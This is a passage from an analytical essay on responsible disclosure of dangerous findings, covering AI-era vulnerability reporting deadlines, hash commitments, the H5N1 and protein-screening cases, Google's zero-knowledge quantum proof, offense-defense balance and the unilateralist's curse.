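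Part of the disagreement may come from the kinds of flaws each organisation reports. Project Zero says it files only flaws with substantial severity, so it would gain little by sorting them further. Anthropic reports everything from minor crashes to complete takeovers, and needs to tell maintainers what can wait. A weakness of its system is that an overworked maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a high-severity flaw medium, since Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating.

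### Can maintainers keep up?

Vendors had warned Project Zero that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose flaws to attackers before they were fixed. They also said it might lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero accepted some of these arguments and phased in the change over more than a year.

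Open-source maintainers have a harder problem, because many are volunteers and can't hire more programmers. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, April 2026) described "a seemingly unending deluge of vulnerability reports" from people using AI models. After the November announcements, Marcus Hutchins, who slowed the WannaCry attack in 2017, predicted that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up.

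Silvanovich replied that volunteers were already meeting the new limit. Every flaw that Project Zero reported to a volunteer project in 2026 was fixed in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. Large companies may find the limit harder to meet, judging by Schoen's older figures. For flaws reported in 2021, Linux developers took 15 days on average, Apple 64 and Microsoft 76. Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly patch schedule was partly to blame. A company that releases patches once a month can miss a 30-day deadline even if its programmers finish in a week.

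Anthropic's figures are much less encouraging. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or about 12 percent of the total.

That percentage makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent. An earlier count allows a fairer test. On 22 May, Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. All of those reports were more than five months old by 2 November. Even if every one of the 629 patches known by then had fixed a flaw in that group, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of it. The true share is presumably lower, since some of the patches must have been for later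 reports.

Even this estimate is uncertain. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the outside check it uses for the others, and says they may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Other maintainers may have decided that a real flaw was not worth fixing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicates from its totals in November, so fewer than 1,596 distinct flaws may remain from the May count. The number of patches includes only those Anthropic knows about.

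However, it would take many errors to close the gap with Project Zero's 97 percent. The most likely explanation is that Project Zero sends fewer reports and checks them thoroughly, so a volunteer may get one good report and fix it in a week. Anthropic sends an average of seven or eight reports per project, on top of those from everyone else who has a capable model. Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by suggesting fixes where it can and agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports at once.

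If maintainers can fix only 10 flaws a month and receive reports of 30, a shorter deadline can change which ones they fix but not how many. It might persuade a company to hire more staff, but it has much less effect on an unpaid volunteer, who can quit. Anthropic argues that AI models can now help write patches too, which may ease the shortage of maintainers. But someone still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else, and Anthropic's own figures don't yet show patches keeping pace with reports.

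Anthropic has also had trouble keeping to its existing 90-day deadline. In June, Garrity counted ten flaws that Anthropic had not revealed by the deadline, and 168 more that were due to reach it within a month. In November, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on critical and high-severity flaws that were already overdue. This probably protected users, since publishing many unfixed flaws at once would have helped attackers. But makers have little reason to take a deadline seriously if the finder keeps extending it.

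Project Zero could enforce its deadlines because it rarely had to publish an unfixed flaw. It did so 60 times in ten years, and argued that so few reports gave attackers little help. On 2 November, Anthropic knew of no patch for nearly 4,500 of the flaws it had reported. If even a tenth of those were real, serious and still unfixed when their deadlines passed, Anthropic would have to either extend the deadlines again or publish several times as many unfixed flaws as Project Zero did in a decade. Attackers can now also use AI to turn a published description into an exploit.

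Anthropic can also send reports more slowly, and to some extent it already does. It says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not yet reported, because they lack the capacity. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic sends a report. Until then no maintainer is working on a patch, and anyone with a similar model can find the same flaw.

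## Publishing a result while holding back the dangerous part

Anthropic can commit itself to the details of a flaw before anyone has fixed it, without revealing what the flaw is. It publishes a short code computed from the details, and outsiders can check the details against the code once they come out. This is one of several ways to publish part of a finding. They differ in how much readers learn and who can check it:

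| Technique | What readers learn | What stays hidden | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed note or hash commitment | That a text exists, and perhaps since when | The whole text | Nobody until the author releases it |
| Redaction | The result | The method or the data | Only people who saw the full version |
| Managed access | The result and the general approach | The sensitive data | People whom a gatekeeper approves |
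| Zero-knowledge proof | That a precise claim is true | How the author achieved it | Anyone |

### The French sealed note

Joliot's team refused to delay publication in April 1939, but stopped publishing after the war began that September. It continued its experiments, and in October it tested a sphere 90 centimetres across, filled with wet uranium oxide. The multiplication factor k was far below one, so a chain reaction would die out. On 30 October the team left its conclusions in a sealed envelope at the Académie des sciences in Paris. The Academy had accepted such envelopes since the eighteenth century, usually from scientists who wanted proof of priority but were not ready to publish.

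The note was opened on 10 August 1948, according to a doctoral thesis on the team (Delime, 2022). In it, the team had concluded that a uniform mixture of hydrogen and ordinary uranium would almost certainly never sustain a chain reaction, and had listed better options, including heavy water. A rival could have saved months by reading this in 1939. The contents stayed secret for nine years, although German troops occupied Paris for four of them.

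The team lost some credit by not publishing. That autumn Kowarski had found an equation for calculating k. According to Delime, physicists generally credit it to Fermi, because the French published nothing during the war. A sealed note can prove who had an idea first, but scientists tend to credit the person whose work they read. Nobody at the Academy checked the physics either. Szilard's plan to lodge papers with journals would at least have let a few laboratories exchange copies.

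Papers held back this way can also be forgotten. After escaping to England, Halban and Kowarski wrote more secret papers, including one from October 1941 on the parts needed for a reactor. Enerzine, a French energy news site, reports that the Royal Society found these papers only decades later, while cataloguing its archives.

### Anthropic's ledger of hashes

Some scientists protected their priority with anagrams, which didn't require anyone to guard an envelope. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. But the same letters can spell more than one message. When Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn in an anagram, Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars.

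A hash avoids this problem. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a text of any length. With SHA-3-512, the method Anthropic uses, the code always has 128 characters. The same text always gives the same code, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text, or to find two texts with the same code. A finder can use it like this:

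1. Write up the finding and add a long random string.
2. Calculate the hash of both together and publish it.
3. Publish the write-up and the random string when it is safe to do so.
4. Let anyone recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing the hashed description. Without it, someone who suspected a particular kind of flaw in a program could hash thousands of likely descriptions and see whether one matched the published hash.

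By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries, one for each finding the company had reported or planned to report. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, an entry shows only a hash and a date until the company has told the software's maintainer about the flaw. The entry then also shows when the flaw was discovered and how serious it is. The program's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends.

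Anthropic can't change the details later without breaking the match with the hash, but the hash doesn't prove the date. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and says that some may be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. If two finders dispute who was first, an outsider should trust only the date on which someone independent saw or archived the entry. The choice of date could decide the dispute when several people find the same flaw within weeks of each other.

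A hash also can't show that a finding is real. A dishonest finder could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic makes this harder to hide by leaving withdrawn entries on the ledger. A hash gives users no information that would help them protect themselves, so it is mainly useful for settling credit and holding the finder to account.

### The bird flu papers

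By August 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it since 2003, but it very rarely passed from one person to another. That month, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Each team had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

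The US government had helped fund both teams. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not compel the authors or journals to comply.

The board argued that releasing a virus like this could cause a catastrophe, so even a small chance of misuse was too high. Governments would still get the warning that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Opponents replied that laboratories tracking the virus needed to know which genetic changes to look for in samples from birds and patients. They added that a skilled virologist could probably reconstruct the methods anyway. Countries where the virus was circulating had also supplied samples, and might stop if scientists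 kept the results from them.

The board's proposal depended on giving the full papers to people who needed them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a clear plan for this. The government could not produce one in time. Nobody had settled who would hold the full papers or decide who could read them, and hundreds of people might have a good reason to ask. American export rules exempt openly published research, but sharing a restricted version with foreigners might require licences. If a government agency held the full papers, someone might also obtain them under freedom of information law.

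In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, to Geneva. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and they preferred to delay the papers and publish them in full rather than publish shortened versions at once.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, which many people had misunderstood. The board had also heard more about how the results could help track the virus. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been set up to favour publication. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send the final version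 to *Science*, and granted it in April. The papers appeared in May and June.

The new evidence gave the board some reason to change its mind, but the lack of a channel for sharing the details only with people who needed them probably mattered too. The board had wanted that middle course, and without it had to choose between releasing everything and keeping the details from people who were tracking the virus. Nobody is known to have misused the papers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew up a list of worrying genetic changes for laboratories to watch for, though the same change can have different effects in different strains.

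Redaction lasted longer in 2013, when Californian health officials reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. While the sequence was secret, few other scientists could test that belief. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public.

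### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A study led by Microsoft had the kind of channel that the flu researchers lacked. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders against the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether freely available AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that the software no longer recognised it. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on a computer and ran them through four screening programs, which did not reliably catch them. They never made the proteins, so they don't know how many would have worked.

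Wittmann and colleagues handled this like a software vulnerability, privately telling the people who could fix the screening programs and working with them on patches. By the time *Science* published the study in October 2025, about two years after the work began, patched programs caught an average of 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. They still missed the other 3 percent, and the patches made no difference at DNA companies that don't screen orders.

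The published paper described the problem, the general approach and the results. The sensitive data and code went to IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that works on the safe use of biotechnology. Researchers who want them must say who they are and what they plan to do, and IBBIS reviews each request, more strictly for more sensitive material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep this going, and the agreement provides for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for passing the data and code on if IBBIS can't continue. Neither Breit's committee in 1940 nor the flu board had worked out how its secrecy would end.

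The channel was also easier to build than the one the flu board wanted, because far fewer people needed the data to do their jobs and an independent organisation, rather than a government, could hold the data.

Restricting access protects the data much better than the idea. Readers now know that redesigned proteins could get past the old software, and the design tools are public, so a capable person might repeat the experiment without asking IBBIS. The patches probably did more for safety than the restricted access did. Publishing the result would have been much harder to justify if no patch had been possible.

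### Google's proof about a future quantum computer

In March 2026, Google reported that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and many other systems with far fewer computing resources than earlier published estimates. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published the new estimate but kept the method secret. They used a zero-knowledge proof to show that the central part of the method existed.

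The cryptography uses points on a mathematical curve. A user's private key is a very large number, and the public key is the point you get by adding an agreed starting point to itself that many times. Ordinary computers can easily calculate the public key from the private key, but they have no practical way to do the reverse. A large enough quantum computer could do so with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994.

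The difficulty of breaking a key with a quantum computer depends mainly on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates the computation requires. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates are basic operations that take up most of the running time. Google had two versions of its circuit, the sequence of operations the computer would carry out. One used fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other used fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Each logical qubit consists of hundreds of physical ones. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number previously thought necessary, could break a key in minutes.

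Craig Gidney had found the improvement a year earlier. He had published similar results before, but he writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that this time people questioned whether he should. Replacing this cryptography takes years, so publishing a detailed attack might help attackers more than defenders. Publishing only the numbers was risky too. Babbush and Neven point out in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone could break it can itself do damage. The proof was a compromise between publishing the attack and publishing only the numbers. Google discussed the disclosure with the US government and urged other teams to follow its example.

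The proof covers one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. The full attack repeats this step 28 times, so its cost largely determines the total. Google's procedure went as follows:

1. It wrote a program that simulates the secret circuit on an ordinary computer. This is normally very hard for quantum circuits, but these use a restricted set of operations.
2. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and would have stopped with an error if any answer had been wrong.
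3. It counted the qubits and gates and checked that they stayed within the limits Google claimed.
4. Google ran the program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a short proof that a program ran correctly without revealing its secret input.
5. Google published the proof, which anyone can check.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates the fourth step with a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the total was 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

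The tests can't rule out rare mistakes, but they are good enough here because the attack can tolerate occasional errors. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have a chance of 0.999⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 8,000, of passing all 9,024 tests. Google also published a hash of the circuit, so if it ever releases the circuit, readers can check that it is the one that passed. The proof doesn't show how soon anyone could build the machine, or whether 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, because those estimates depend on assumptions about hardware.

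### The forged proof

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof of a seemingly better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's checking software accepted the proof, although no such circuit existed.

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had attacked the simulator, not the quantum problem. To save computing time, Google's program skipped some checks on the secret input. Ryan gave it invalid operation codes, which made it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. The true number of Toffoli gates was nearly six million. The program also let him erase a qubit, which these circuits are not supposed to do, making it much easier to keep the circuit small.

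Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised version on 15 April. Trail of Bits says the scientific claims were unaffected. But for two weeks the proof did not establish them, because a false claim could have passed the same check. Someone hostile who found the flaw first could have announced a fake breakthrough and frightened cryptocurrency owners, one of the harms Google wanted to prevent.

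Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. This is fair, but the shift can still be an improvement. Ryan could inspect Google's program and find the flaws because Google had published it with thorough instructions, whereas no outsider could have inspected the private judgement of a few experts who had seen the circuit.

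### Two months of secrecy

Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted from the start that the secrecy would help much. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he wrote that once other groups knew a smaller circuit existed, they might soon find it. A reader recalled that in 2017, researchers announced an attack on an existing kind of cryptography but held back the details, and someone else worked out the attack within a week.

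On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Its circuits are very close to Google's, with about 1.5 percent more qubits and 11 percent fewer Toffoli gates, according to figures collected in Ivezic's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). By September, an open challenge had produced a circuit with fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), which warns that the groups don't count resources in exactly the same way.

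| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | 1,162 | about 1.7 million |

Google's team had already published the main clue. Adding two points requires a multiplication, which uses more resources than any other part of the process. A few months earlier, in a paper on a different algorithm, the team had described how to do such multiplications with fewer qubits. Gidney says the team knew that anyone could work out the secret from its earlier papers, and that Schrottenloher did so. "To keep one secret, you have to keep another," he writes. Protecting the circuit properly would also have meant withholding useful work on multiplication.

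Gidney gives three more reasons why proofs like this are unlikely to protect a secret for long:

- Announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He says his team's paper led directly to a public contest to design better circuits.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
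- The proof identifies who has the secret, so a criminal or a government knows whom to threaten. If a capable quantum computer already existed, he thinks it would be idiotic to announce that only you knew how to make its attacks much cheaper.

The first two reasons may not explain all of Schrottenloher's speed. He was already working on the problem. He and two colleagues had a circuit with about as few qubits as Google's, though it needed around a thousand times as many gates. A Chinese group published a related method within days of Google's announcement. Someone might have found a circuit like Google's that year even if Google had said nothing.

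In any case, two months of secrecy did very little good. No existing quantum computer can run the circuits. Google aims to finish moving its own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in 2029, and many others will take longer. To protect users, the secret would have had to last until they had switched or someone had built a quantum computer that could run the circuits, whichever came first. The estimate helped defenders, but they would have had it just as soon if Google had published the circuits too. Google had urged other teams to copy its approach, but Gidney now thinks its benefits are negligible and writes that "we should just publish openly."

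### The comparison with 1940

Some months before Google's announcement, Aaronson warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates. He compared them to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in England who calculated in March 1940 that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235 rather than many tons. They sent the result to the British government and did not publish it, although Frisch had published his work on fission only a year earlier.

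Aaronson thought of Frisch and Peierls again when he heard about Google's proof, but the cryptographers and security experts he most respected strongly disagreed with the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish, even if that frightened people still using vulnerable systems, because perhaps those people needed to be frightened.

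Their objection is strong, because users of vulnerable cryptography can replace it, whereas nobody in 1940 could protect a city against an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls also withheld their estimate itself, which could have persuaded a hostile government that a bomb was worth building. Google withheld only the circuit and published its estimate, because people planning to replace vulnerable cryptography need to know how large a quantum computer would threaten it.

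## Deciding whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The cryptographers who thought Google should publish its circuits and the physicists who kept quiet in 1940 may both have been right, because people could do very different things with the two findings. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the differences that matter. They were responding to a dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2, in which AI researchers on both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security. Those arguments often make sense for software flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that they hold in every field.

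In international relations, the "offense-defense balance" describes how easy attacking is compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to a piece of knowledge. The balance favours attackers if publication would help people who want to do harm more than it helps people who want to prevent it. The balance covers only the effect on deliberate misuse. Publication also advances science and the economy, so a finding that slightly favours attackers may still be worth publishing.

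### The factors

Publication helps attackers less if they would discover the knowledge themselves or hear about it from each other anyway, or if they can't use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useful only to someone who already has money, equipment and a lot of further knowledge. Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too, for example by practising against a published detection system until they can evade it.

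A warning helps defenders less if they already know about the danger. It is valuable when a system has many possible weaknesses and nobody knows which one to worry about, but it adds little when there is only one way to misuse a technology and everyone can see it. If defenders didn't already know, the warning's value depends on how many more people will then work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and whether it can reach the people who need it. For example, a company can repair its own website for all its users at once, but fixing a weakness in a door lock requires someone to visit every door.

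Greater potential harm makes the decision more important but doesn't determine whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula for combining the factors, so two careful people could answer every question the same way and still disagree. They recommend comparing several ways of publishing, since a finder can release the basic idea, the detailed results or a finished tool.

### Whom publication helps most

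Publication mainly helps attackers who can use a finding but couldn't have made it themselves, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. This group can be large because using a result is usually easier than discovering it. Readers already know that the problem has a solution and don't have to try the approaches that failed.

A rough way to express this is:

gain from publication = (chance of being able to use it) × (chance of not getting it otherwise)

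Publication helps attackers most when they could use a finding but would be unlikely to discover it themselves. In an invented example, an amateur has a 5 percent chance of being able to use a finding and almost no chance of discovering it, so publication raises the amateur's chance of using it by about 5 percentage points. A government laboratory could certainly use it but has an 80 percent chance of discovering it anyway, so its gain is 20 points. A competent criminal with a 70 percent chance of being able to use it and a 10 percent chance of discovering it gains 63 points. It therefore proves little to say that a hostile government could have found something by itself. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers.

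Publication helps people who can use a finding but couldn't have made it themselves, and this group is larger for some findings than for others. If only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, the group includes nearly everyone else who can use it. Publishing a working exploit helps even people who don't understand how it works. Skilled attackers can write their own code once they know the idea, so leaving out the code protects mainly against less skilled ones.

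### Blaze's master keys

In a building with master keys, each tenant's key opens one door and the manager's key opens them all. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, applied code-breaking methods to mechanical locks and showed in *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002) that someone with an ordinary key and access to the lock it opens could make the master key. The attack was cheap, took minutes and left no trace. Schwartz (2003) reported in *Master Key Copying Revealed* that Marc Weber Tobias, a security consultant, gave the instructions to a 15-year-old, who made a master key.

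Blaze sent the paper to a journal and quietly shared the details with police, locksmiths and security specialists during the autumn of 2002. A draft leaked onto the internet. AT&T then alerted police forces across the United States, and Blaze went public in January 2003. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), a fact sheet for users of such locks, he argued that the secret could no longer be kept and that a warning would now do more good than harm.

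Many locksmiths were furious. Blaze says in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) that most of the angry letters he got called him a moron, because everyone already knew about the attack, and irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought these complaints contradicted each other, but both could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths. Locksmiths did know the method. An instructor at the lock company Schlage taught it, and Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote that anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys would know it. But it could still have been news to most of the people who might misuse it, which would put those people in the Goldilocks zone.

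But Tobias said that security managers, who needed to protect themselves against the attack, didn't know about it either. The only simple and complete remedy Blaze could offer them was to give up master keys. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but they were not widely used, and owners had to replace existing locks one at a time.

### Three findings compared

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss software flaws and master keys. Their nuclear example is 1960s research on uranium enrichment, but whether publication helps attackers or defenders more is also a question for the number of neutrons released per fission, which Joliot's team and researchers at Columbia published in April 1939.

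| | Flaw in a web browser | Master-key attack, 2003 | Neutron count, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Quite possibly, since others search the same code | Some already had it | Probably, once another laboratory measured it |
| Can they use it? | Yes, if they have an exploit or can write one | Yes, with cheap tools and little skill | Only a state could, after years of further work |
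| Would defenders know anyway? | The maker usually doesn't | Locksmiths knew, but most building managers didn't | A few physicists suspected, but governments didn't know |
| Does a fix exist? | Yes, a patch | Yes, but it is costly or inconvenient | No |
| Who will work on it? | The maker | Lock companies and building owners | Physicists, but mainly by working towards a bomb |
| Can the fix be spread? | Yes, often automatically | Only one lock at a time | There is nothing to spread |
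| What decides it | A patch can reach most users quickly | Replacing locks is slow and expensive | Nobody can defend a city against the bomb |
| Who gains more | Defenders, if the maker patches first | Close | Attackers |

The conclusion about browsers depends on someone writing the patch. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could reasonably say that makers often needed only a few weeks to do so. If a volunteer has hundreds of AI-generated reports waiting, a flaw in his program may stay unpatched much longer, and publishing it then looks more like the master-key case.

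I would be too simple to treat all lock owners alike.

Publication helped tenants more than universities, because a tenant in a block of flats can change one lock, as Blaze tells friends to do, while a university may have thousands. Blaze was probably right to publish, since the draft had already leaked, but nobody seems to have measured whether break-ins rose or fell afterwards. The programmer Bram Cohen made a related criticism at the time, asking whether Blaze knew how common different ways of breaking into locks were in practice, or what better locks cost to make.

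The neutron count is the clearest of the three cases, because defenders couldn't use it to build any protection. Shevlane and Dafoe note similarly that a blueprint for an enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a better bunker. They see a similar problem with some viruses, since a warning is worth less when nobody can make a vaccine. Publication did alert some people in 1939, including George Thomson in Britain. But the governments that paid attention could respond only by investigating the same weapon, so defenders and attackers wanted the knowledge for much the same purpose.

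The number did have one protective use, against accidents. Adler and von Halban warned in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (May 1939) that a system with a high concentration of uranium might explode, and considered how to control it. Shevlane and Dafoe concentrate on deliberate attacks, but suggest that similar questions apply to careless use.

### "Someone else will publish"

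Attackers may also get a finding because another researcher publishes it. Researchers often cite this as a reason to publish, since withholding a result achieves little if a rival will publish it next month. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than estimate the effect of one paper. If everyone publishes because someone else would, the field will release findings that all its members would have preferred to keep secret.

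This resembles rule consequentialism, the moral theory that a rule is right if its general acceptance would have consequences at least as good as those of any alternative. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the theory in a related context.

A lone researcher can't make others follow a disclosure rule, and a rule that would work well if everyone followed it may achieve nothing, or even do harm, when only the most scrupulous people do. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed in 1939 that fission releases more neutrons than it takes to start it. He saw that this might lead to a bomb and at first resolved to tell nobody, but his silence kept nothing secret because other physicists published the same discovery.

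It is also odd to count an attacker's own discovery, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, but ignore publication by a colleague, because the attacker ends up with the same knowledge either way. Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines partly because they expected others to find the same flaws.

Still, Shevlane and Dafoe have identified a real danger, because the prediction that a rival will publish can be self-fulfilling. If two laboratories each expect the other to publish, both will. Researchers who want the credit also have a motive to overestimate how close their rivals are to the same discovery.

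The right question probably depends on who is asking. Journal editors and funders make rules for many people, so they should ask what the whole field ought to do. A researcher with no influence over others should estimate how long the secret would last and compare that with how long defenders need. Two months of secrecy is enough if the software's maker can write and distribute a patch in six weeks, but nearly useless if users need years to replace their cryptography. She can also promise to withhold her results for as long as others do the same, as the American physicists offered to do in 1939.

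### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone weighs the risks honestly, somebody may get the answer wrong. Suppose five groups have made the same finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The finding stays secret only if all five judge correctly:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

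If several groups make the same dangerous discovery and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five groups and 88 percent with twenty. The same arithmetic applies to leaks from an embargo, but here nobody breaks a promise. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The group most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone, so dangerous findings are published too often even if all the groups mean well and their estimates are right on average.

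Economists know a similar problem from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

The 41 percent figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Researchers in one field read the same papers and may share blind spots. If the groups always made their mistakes together, the chance would fall to 10 percent. The model also assumes that the groups disagree only about what is best for everyone. Joliot's refusal in 1939 fits the model only partly, since he also wanted to publish first.

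Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is for the groups to share their evidence and try to agree. This may be impossible if they don't know about each other, and they may disagree about whether to share a dangerous finding at all.

A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. Before publishing, it should consider that its decision matters only if everyone else has decided against publishing, which is some evidence that it is being too optimistic. In one model, good and bad outcomes are equally likely and a group's typical error is as large as the typical amount at stake. If two groups could publish, each should do so only if it estimates a benefit above about half that amount. With four groups, the estimate should exceed the whole amount. Researchers can't calculate this precisely in practice, but they can require a larger estimated benefit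 when many others could publish.

The remaining remedy is to let someone else decide, whether through a law, an existing custom or a majority vote. A group that can't hold a vote can try to imagine how one would go. Members can still think the decision is wrong as long as they comply with it, as Fermi did when Szilard and Teller outvoted him. In the five-group example, a majority vote would cut the chance of a wrong publication from 41 percent to just under 1 percent, because three groups would have to make the same mistake. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and waited until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the following February.

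Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic member could block a useful publication. PHP's security team had this difficulty with its memory flaw, when it worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. National laws have a different weakness, because if countries decide separately, a finding can still be published in the most permissive one and reach the others.

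### When the group is wrong

Deferring to the group can also suppress things that people ought to know. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past defiance may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes this concession against them. But they also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that defiance may have been useful because earlier societies were too deferential. That would not make it as useful among today's scientists, who win prizes for being original and first.

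Their reply is reasonable, but the master-key case shows how much depends on who belongs to the group. Before 2003, locksmiths were best placed to publish the attack, and they had kept quiet about it for generations. If Blaze had deferred to them, tenants and building managers would not have learned about it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote might include everyone affected, and such a vote would probably have favoured a warning. But nobody could have held it without telling the voters about the attack. An outside reviewer who doesn't benefit from the secret could represent them instead. Deferring makes most sense when the other members of the group have judged the danger independently and have nothing to gain from silence.

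### Openness as a security measure

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Dartmouth engineering professor Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argues that secrecy can weaken the country that relies on it. He took the title from a remark by Niels Bohr, who had doubted Szilard's pact. Kantrowitz accepts that publication also helps rivals, but claims that in a long peacetime competition, an open society gains more from it than its rivals do.

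His main reason is that outsiders catch mistakes. He distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect. Critics can attack a cherished error in journals and meetings when science is open, but in a secret project the dispute tends to become a political fight that the more powerful side wins. Walther Bothe's measurement of carbon was an ordinary error, but even that error was harder to notice without Fermi's figure for comparison.

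Kantrowitz also draws on the dispute between the NSA and academic cryptographers. The agency feared that a few mathematicians working openly would show other countries that their codes were weak. He argues that the agency must therefore have expected those countries' secret experts to miss what the mathematicians would find, and that its own experts might miss things too. This doesn't show that secret research usually falls behind. The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, well before academics published it around 1990.

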